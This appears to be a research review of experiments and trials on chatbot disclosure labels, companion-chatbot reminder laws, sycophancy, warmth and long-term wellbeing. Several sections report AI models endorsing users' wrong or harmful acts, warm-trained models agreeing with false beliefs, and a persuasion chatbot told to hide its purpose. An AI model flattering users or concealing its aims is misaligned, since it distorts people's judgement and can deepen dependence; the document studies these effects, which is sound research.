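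An AI label can affect people more when they can't otherwise tell where something came from. In Li and Aral's experiment, people saw identical text presented as either an AI's answer or an ordinary search result, and they trusted it less when they thought an AI had produced it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore limit their conclusion to direct conversations with chatbots and leave open whether labels are useful on social media posts.

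Revealing the chatbot's instructions gave people new information and cut persuasion by about half. People argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and rated their warmth towards the chatbot about five points lower on a 100-point scale. They also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Their wariness was justified, because the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose.

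People who are less persuaded are not necessarily judging better. Some of the chatbot's arguments may have been sound, and the experiment doesn't show whether people became better at separating those from the weak ones or simply discounted everything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a similar difficulty for governments that want to use chatbots for public information, because honestly stating their purpose could lose them goodwill too. They also point out that users depend on the operator to state its purpose truthfully, so they want such statements to be binding and open to audit. The researchers in the experiment wrote the chatbot's instructions and had every reason to reveal them, which would not be true of a dishonest campaign.

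### Reminders on companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, require more than a single notice. California's SB 243 and New York's A6767 both require companies to tell users that the chatbot is not human (Oduro, *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, 2026). They also require procedures for recognising suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis lines. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours (The State News, 2026). The hope is that repeated reminders that the companion is a machine will make users less likely to become dependent on it.

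Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, dispute this in an opinion paper published in February 2026. They argue that compulsory reminders may not work and could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The Independent explains that someone who turns to a chatbot because they are upset might be hurt again by a reminder that the one they are confiding in is fundamentally separate from them. The two researchers don't oppose all reminders, but they want studies of when to send or pause them, how to word them and, as MSUToday (2026) reports, how they affect emotional dependence.

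They offer an argument, not experimental evidence, and no experiment directly supports the laws either. The British study suggests that a reminder would teach users little, but a few minutes of debate about policy is a poor model for months of nightly conversation with a companion. Someone can know that a chatbot is a program and still feel that it cares. Even if a reminder tells users nothing new, it could interrupt someone who has been typing for three hours and give them a reason to stop.

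North Carolina's proposed SB 624 deals more directly with the feeling that the chatbot cares. According to Tech Policy Press, it would require companion chatbots to state that they are statistical models designed to mimic conversation and that they don't experience emotions such as love. Users may be more likely to be mistaken about this than about whether the chatbot is human. The same article suggests that lawmakers consider replacing fixed schedules with reminders limited to emotional or intimate conversations. A false belief about the chatbot matters most in those conversations, but they are also where Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a reminder would hurt. To find out whether such reminders help more than they harm, researchers would have to randomly assign users to different reminders, or to none, and track their distress and dependence for weeks.

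## Experiments on warm, agreeable and non-judgemental AI

A chatbot can make people feel accepted by speaking kindly to them or by taking their side. People may also feel safe with it because no person is listening. The difference between kindness and agreement matters because a kind chatbot can still tell users when they are wrong.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The fullest evidence on agreement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They began by counting how often 11 language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. Their headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It draws on three sets of messages:

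- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where strangers decide who is at fault in a quarrel, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The human rate was zero, because the researchers picked only posts in which the forum had blamed the writer.
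- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The 49% matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to mean percentage points. There was no human comparison for the harmful acts. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which made up fewer than a third of a typical model's replies.

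Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, and registered their plans in advance. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

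| Effect of an agreeing reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Live chat about own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right (1–7) | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Trust in the adviser's competence (0–7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
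| Trust in the adviser's integrity (0–7) | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice (1–7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The agreeing replies also affected what people wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

In the live chat, trust rose by less than half a point, while people's belief that they were right rose by a full point. A company that tracked only trust would have missed the larger change.

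Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label weakened the effect on judgement. In the first experiment, half the replies had a warm, human-like tone and half a neutral one, and people who read an agreeing reply became just as sure of themselves either way. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who thought an AI had written it rated its integrity about a point lower, but the reply influenced them just as much.

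One possible reason is that the agreeing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and users may not notice when it is missing. Participants often described the agreeing chatbot as fair or objective, and in the second experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

The experiments leave out the ordinary case of a chatbot that neither approves nor condemns. In the live chat described in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers also tried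 neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

The live chat also had no independent verdict on who was right, and the critical chatbot presumably condemned some participants who had behaved well. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can change how people see their own quarrels, but not that the agreeing chatbot made their views less accurate. The imagined quarrels come with a verdict, but it reflects the norms of one Reddit forum. All three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange. They did not check whether participants later apologised, or whether the effect grows or fades over weeks of use.

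### How much agreement people trust

More agreement from a chatbot doesn't always increase people's trust in it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) prepared critical, neutral, mildly supportive, flattering and gushing replies to accounts of conflicts at work and in private life. Among 1,003 participants, trust rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell once the replies became flattering. Ratings of the AI's competence followed the same pattern.

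This result is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who compared agreement only with disapproval, because a mildly supportive reply might have earned more trust than either. But the participants in Yu and Rau's study read about invented conflicts and had no stake in the outcome. They also had to rate whether each reply was "just telling me what I wanted to hear", which may have made them suspicious of flattery. Someone describing their own quarrel gets no such prompt and has more reason to welcome a favourable answer. Trust fell more sharply for work conflicts and somewhat less for some private ones, where people may want support more than analysis.

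Users also seem to lose more trust in a flattering chatbot when they can check the facts. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 people. Those who used a model that went along with false beliefs relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group.

Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as users want. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly agreeable, one told to be strongly agreeable, and one given no special instructions. They tested each version with general knowledge questions and with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. They then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

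| Version | General knowledge, no pressure | Final answers correct under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The strongly agreeable version did as well as the others on general knowledge but nearly always ended with a wrong answer when the simulated user pushed back. Yet people trusted the accuracy-first version less than the version without special instructions (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and considered it less respectful than any other version. The two agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the one without special instructions.

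These participants didn't know they were choosing a less accurate assistant, because the policy questions had no right answers and they never saw the test results. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed tone and agreement together, so they can't tell which change people disliked.

The agreeable versions also did no measurable harm to the participants. People changed their opinions about equally often with each version. In a second study, 198 people revised emails after feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. The emails were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager, and an AI graded them, so the study is weak evidence about harder work in which honest criticism matters more.

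### Training a model to be warm

Many developers want chatbots to be friendly without flattering users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training can achieve this. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, and asked the original and warm models the same questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

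The warm models made more mistakes in all four areas. The increase in error rate ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.4. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but increases that large must come from particular models or kinds of question, since the average increase in every area was below 10.

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the researchers' example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Sadness widened the gap most in these tests, and users in distress may be especially likely to choose a warm chatbot.

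Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, accuracy stayed roughly the same or improved. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm also tended to increase errors, though less and not as consistently as training did.

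The researchers suggest that models learn the conflict between warmth and honesty from people, who often soften the truth to protect a relationship. The raters whose preferences guide a model's training may also reward kindness over correctness. If so, a model trained to sound like a friend may also learn to avoid contradicting users.

However, the rewritten replies contained validating language as well as sympathy and informal wording. The training may therefore have taught the models something close to agreeing with users, as well as a friendly tone. The models are also older than those most people now use, and developers may train current ones more carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect.

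### Friendly answers to factual questions

Even if warmth didn't make a model less accurate, it could make users less careful. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this by changing only the style of a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions with the chatbot's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw plain answers, and the other saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words, an opening of "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. Everyone could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

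People were more likely to accept a wrong answer from the friendly chatbot (p = 0.030). The researchers stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but warmth also roughly doubled the odds that people accepted right answers (p = 0.057). The simplest explanation is that friendliness made people more willing to accept any answer. Friendliness had no significant effect on overall accuracy, which is consistent with gains on right answers offsetting losses on wrong ones.

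Warmth did not clearly affect whether people checked the chatbot's answers, which depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People with more general trust in chatbots checked less. Visiting more websites did not predict better accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. The sample may be unusual, since many people dropped out when they learned they would have to install tracking software.

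In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that researchers at Penn State and the University of Georgia studied a conversational style rather than a warm one. In the study, 477 people each asked one question of what they thought was a new health assistant. It always replied with false health claims, in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the claims more credible in the more conversational style, even when they were as implausible as ginger being more effective against cancer than chemotherapy.

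The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had an optional button for checking the evidence, and some had to click such a button before continuing. The rest had no way to check. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. People who choose to check may already be more doubtful, so the optional button may have reduced trust less than it seems. McVerry gives no effect sizes, and because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the buttons would also make people doubt true answers.

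### Confiding in a machine

The argument for felt safety is that fear of judgement stops people from getting help. A patient may not tell his doctor that he has stopped taking his tablets, and a new employee may be too embarrassed to ask what a common abbreviation means. If they raise these things with a chatbot because it can't think less of them, it may be able to give advice that fits their situation.

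Some evidence suggests that people confide in machines. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which users disclosed more to AI than to people. *Self-Disclosure to AI* (Jiang, 2024) describes BlabDroid, a project in which the artist Alexander Reben used small, harmless-looking robots to ask people personal questions. People told the robots intimate thoughts and secrets, often more readily than one would expect them to tell a person. Jiang suggests that this happens because machines seem neutral and people are less inhibited when they feel anonymous. The essay gives no figures for a comparable group questioned by people, so it does not show how much more people confide in machines.

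The experiments on tone and agreement give little sign that people write more to a friendlier system. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people exchanged an average of 3.57 messages with the accuracy-first version and between 3.28 and 3.41 with the others, although they found the accuracy-first version less respectful. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were no more likely to write to the friendly chatbot than to the plain one. But these participants were paid to do tasks on impersonal subjects. Someone with an embarrassing medical problem has more to fear from judgement, so a gentle tone might matter more to them.

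Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people with such a problem to talk to a machine or to a person. They would then compare what participants admitted with their medical records, and track who sought treatment and how soon. Counting personal disclosures wouldn't be enough, because a person who goes over the same grievance every night discloses a great deal and may get no closer to resolving it.

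The benefit also depends on how the chatbot replies. Someone who admits shouting at her sister may become less willing to apologise if the chatbot takes her side, as participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

Confiding in a chatbot may also be less private than it feels. Jiang points out that the company running it may store the conversation, analyse it or use it for training. Users who feel safe because no person is listening may be wrong about who can read their words later. Strict limits on storing and using conversations would protect them better than a reassuring tone.

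### Warmth without agreement

If people open up more to a warm system, developers would want one that is warm but doesn't flatter its users. Two experiments varied warmth and agreement separately, and both suggest that a warm system can keep its users' trust without agreeing with them.

In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, some participants read criticism from an AI in the tone of a close friend, while others read it in a neutral tone. Tone made no clear difference to how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends, but it did affect their trust in the AI's integrity. With a neutral tone, an agreeing reply raised this trust by 0.61 points compared with a critical one. The published estimates imply that with a warm tone the difference shrank to about 0.04 points.

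This is encouraging for developers, but the evidence is fragile. The confidence interval for the change only just excludes zero, and tone had no clear effect on people's trust in the AI's competence or their wish to use it again. Participants read a single prepared reply about an imagined quarrel, whereas a chatbot that criticises people over a real quarrel has to remain kind when they argue with it.

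In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars in a live conversation with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either praised the user or spoke neutrally, and either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic their chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

| | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
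|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Spoke neutrally | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement seemed insincere to users when the chatbot also praised them, but genuine when its tone was neutral. A chatbot that praised users but still presented both sides seemed about as authentic as one that agreed in a neutral tone. Sun and Wang warn that neutral agreement may therefore be more manipulative, since users are less likely to notice it. A rule against excessive compliments wouldn't prevent a chatbot from presenting only the arguments its user already believes in a neutral tone.

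However, participants rated the praising chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81), so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a strong contrast in warmth. The researchers also inferred the effects on trust partly from a statistical model linking trust to authenticity. People's opinions of self-driving cars did not change overall.

Combining warmth with honest disagreement is harder in a deployed model than in an experiment. Cheng and colleagues prepared their warm criticism in advance, while the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm became more likely to accept users' mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either would work. A model that learned to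 disagree kindly would still make errors, and the experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that users might be less likely to reject those errors when the answers are friendly.

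## Trials of chatbot use and wellbeing over several weeks

A chatbot that comforts someone for ten minutes may affect them differently after a month of use. Its friendliness may lose its appeal, the user may grow attached to it, and time spent with it may replace time with other people. To separate these effects from other changes in people's lives, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and question them again weeks later.

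### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people could discuss anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how history shaped modern technology.

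Participants answered questionnaires on four outcomes:

- Loneliness (1 to 4) is the feeling of being isolated, however many people someone sees.
- Socialisation (0 to 5) is how much contact someone has with family and friends.
- Emotional dependence (1 to 5) is the feeling of needing the chatbot, and distress at being separated from it.
- Problematic use (1 to 5, although the paper once gives the scale as 1 to 4) is excessive or compulsive use that harms health or social life.

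At the start, average loneliness was 2.22 and average socialisation was 3.23. After a week with the chatbot, dependence averaged 1.45 and problematic use 1.20, both near the bottom of their scales. The table gives the differences at the end of the trial, adjusted for starting levels, age, gender and daily use. These differences appear to be in points on each scale.

| Outcome | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with open-ended | Longer daily use |
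|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialisation | no clear difference | +0.03 (p = 0.09) | no clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The researchers assigned modes and topics to participants, but participants chose how long to talk, so the figures for daily use are correlations.

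Even the comparisons between modes are doubtful. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so the mode affected how long people used the chatbot. Adjusting for daily use can then undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, six minutes a day is typical with the engaging voice, but someone who types for that long may be an unusually keen user. The adjustment treats these two users as equivalent.

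The differences are also tiny. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, the margin of error for comparing loneliness between two modes is about 0.06 points, which is larger than either difference in the table. In a later version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of either mode or conversation type.

Across all conditions, loneliness and socialisation both fell by about 0.02 points over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT, holidays or the season caused these changes.

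### Heavy use, trust and dependence

Participants talked to ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, just over the required five. The heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes. At the end of the trial, participants who had talked to it longer were lonelier, more dependent on it, and saw less of other people than those who had talked to it less.

Longer conversations may have caused this, but loneliness may also have led people to talk longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't rule out the second explanation, because someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also turn to the chatbot more. The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours every night, because hardly any participants used ChatGPT that much.

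*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year and found signs that social chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected.

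*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of Character.AI, a companion service, to lower wellbeing and less contact with people. Only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they can't know how the missing users were doing. They also didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so people whose social lives were already shrinking may have been more likely to keep using one.

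Fang and colleagues also asked participants at the end of the trial how much they trusted the chatbot. Those who trusted it more had greater emotional dependence (a coefficient of 0.13) and more problematic use (0.05). Trust may lead people to depend on a chatbot, or people who have come to need it may rate it as more trustworthy. Something else could also raise both, such as earlier use of companion chatbots, which was associated with higher dependence scores.

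To show that trust causes dependence, researchers would have to raise trust in a randomly chosen group and see whether dependence increased too. The correlation between trust and dependence still means that a company can't treat a high trust score as proof that its users are well, because some of the most trusting users may struggle most without the chatbot.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

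In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the chatbot's manner much more precisely. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers they could add to a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user, or subtract to make it avoid one. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The relationship-avoiding ones were cold and formal.

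The researchers applied the vector at five strengths to Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions, to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 90% finished the trial, and dropout did not differ between versions.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions, compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
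|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts (0–100) | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (not significant) |

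The measure of emotional health combined questions on mood, anxiety and depression, and the measure of social health covered loneliness and contact with others. People became more attached to the friendlier chatbots without becoming healthier or less lonely. The confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect in either direction.

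The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded, from 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation to four points more by the twentieth. Developers who train models on people's ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a friendly manner over time. Over the month, people's sadness at the end of the week rose and they felt less understood. The moderately relationship-seeking version produced the most attachment, while the most strongly relationship-seeking one put people off.

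Participants reported being fairly comfortable sharing personal thoughts with every version of the chatbot, with an average rating of 68 out of 100. The difference between versions was small, which bears on the argument that people need a warm chatbot before they will confide in it. The researchers did not compare these ratings with what people disclosed, but the ratings suggest that much of the sense of safety comes simply from talking to a machine.

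Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will develop the pattern. This estimate is weaker than it sounds because it only just reached significance in a one-sided test, and "wanting" meant feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

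The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. On a standard test, the rate of sycophancy rose from 37% when the researchers steered the model strongly away from relationships to 89% when they steered it strongly towards them. Participants used somewhat less extreme settings, but part of their attachment may still have come from the model's agreement rather than its warmth.

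### Using a chatbot compared with going without

Comparing two chatbots can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Researchers can test that only if some participants go without a chatbot, or at least use one less.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran the largest such trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked a random half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who had the conversations found them pleasant. Fréget told her that some conversations may prolong rumination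 or reinforce grievances and leave people less inclined to see others.

In a trial this large, an effect can be statistically clear but too small for most users to notice. In their registered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations. They also told the comparison group to keep using AI as usual, so the trial tests the effect of more personal conversations, not of AI as a whole. Participants counted their own days of compliance. The researchers never saw what the chatbots wrote, so they can't tell whether flattering replies did the damage or whether any daily session of dwelling on one's problems would have done the same.

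In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General wellbeing and mood did not change measurably.

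About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they could no longer ask ChatGPT. A tool can therefore reduce contact between people by answering questions they would otherwise have asked each other, even if it doesn't flatter anyone or pose as a friend.

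The result is promising but not secure. People knew which group they were in, and those in the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of giving up AI would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they corrected for dropout, but such corrections can only account for what the researchers know about those who left. They also found that giving up AI did not reduce loneliness more in people who used it for longer each day, so we should be cautious about blaming daily use for the loneliness that Fang and colleagues observed. However, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more.

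*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a smaller trial with 296 students in their first semester. For two weeks, some students texted every day with Sam, a chatbot meant to make people feel accepted, which listened, validated their feelings and checked in on them. Others texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted with another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal. One of the researchers suggested to the university that people get a lot from a chatbot but can't give anything back.

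Sam's failure to reduce loneliness is not evidence of harm, and other research has found benefits. A study described by Knowledge at Wharton found that chatbots programmed to respond with empathy made people significantly less lonely, at least for a short time. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. These findings may be compatible with the French trial if a single conversation eases loneliness briefly but a month of conversations replaces some time with friends. The participants also differed. An older person who lives alone may have little time with friends to lose, while a new student is surrounded by others who want to meet people.

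### Chatbots built for treatment

The most encouraging results come from chatbots that specialists built to treat or prevent mental health problems. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapist-style conversations written by experts. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

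These effects are far larger than any in the trials of general-purpose chatbots, but the comparison favors Therabot for two reasons. Its users started out ill, so they had more room to improve than a cross-section of the population. People on a waiting list also know they are getting nothing yet, so some of the difference may come from expectation or from doing something about the problem every day. A trial comparing Therabot with a self-help workbook or ordinary ChatGPT would show how much Therabot's design contributes.

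The result also depends on safeguards that a consumer product may lack. Therabot directed users to emergency help when it detected a crisis, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a user seemed to be at risk or the chatbot gave bad advice. The trial therefore can't show how safe the same software would be with a million users and no staff monitoring their conversations.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app intended to maintain wellbeing, on university students. The researchers asked students with the app to use it twice a week, and they opened it on 3.5 days a week on average. After six weeks, these students reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations, which means about 63% of them would score above the control group's average. Loneliness fell in both groups during the semester, as one would expect when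 students make friends, but it fell faster among those with the app. The analysis included everyone who had been offered Flourish, even those who rarely used it, so the result does not reflect only the most enthusiastic users.

Flourish and Sam both gave students an AI to talk to, but only Flourish clearly outperformed its comparison group. The trials differed in length, in their measures and in what the comparison groups did, so comparing them can't show which feature made the difference. Still, the results are a reason not to treat wellbeing chatbots as a single kind of product.

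### Attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call the bonds that form in these trials. In *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none established true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan (2026) explains the definitions behind this conclusion in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*.

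In psychology, someone is attached to a person if they want to stay close to them, turn to them in distress, gain the confidence to explore the world from them, and suffer when separated. Liking a chatbot or using it every day is not enough to count as attachment. Problematic use is a separate concept, in which people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other parts of their lives, or continue despite real harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every evening may show none of these signs of problematic use.

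By these standards, the trials show less than their vocabulary suggests. Kirk and colleagues measured several kinds of reliance, as well as sadness at the end of a week's conversations, which resembles distress at separation. They did not test whether the chatbot gave people the confidence to explore. To check participants' answers, they let them choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those participants may have acted out of affection, or out of the politeness that many people show to machines.

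*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming, which suggests that people easily form habits around activities that don't involve a companion.

The review relies on a reconstructed set of studies, because the records of the original database searches had been lost, and it does not claim that the set is complete. Two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. Failure to establish addiction also doesn't show that there is none. A study of ordinary adults who use a chatbot for ten minutes a day is unlikely to include the few people most at risk, and Kirk and colleagues point to reports of mental health crises among vulnerable users.

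Whether chatbot use counts as an addiction may matter less to developers than its consequences. The French participants ate more dinners alone after a month of personal conversations, which counts against those conversations even without a diagnosis of addiction. Clinicians have more reason to distinguish a disorder from an ordinary habit, because treating a habit as a disorder can also do harm.

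### Design choices and wellbeing

These trials varied the chatbot's manner, its memory, the subject of conversation and the purpose it was built for. None randomly varied transparency, so they don't show whether a month of explanations, confidence labels or reminders that the chatbot is an AI leaves people better off.

Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots summaries of earlier conversations, which had no effect on participants' emotional or social health. Participants did notice the memory, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without it.

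What people talked about mattered slightly. In the same trial, half the participants discussed their feelings, health or relationships, and the other half debated British policy. After a month, the first group relied on the chatbot more than the second, by 8.6 points out of 100, but their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse. This gap may reflect a benefit from debating policy rather than harm from personal conversations. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed personal matters were no different, while those who debated policy were better off. However, the researchers did not assign people at random between the one-off and month-long studies, so this explanation is tentative. Developers can influence what users talk about, for example by deciding whether the chatbot opens with a question about their feelings.

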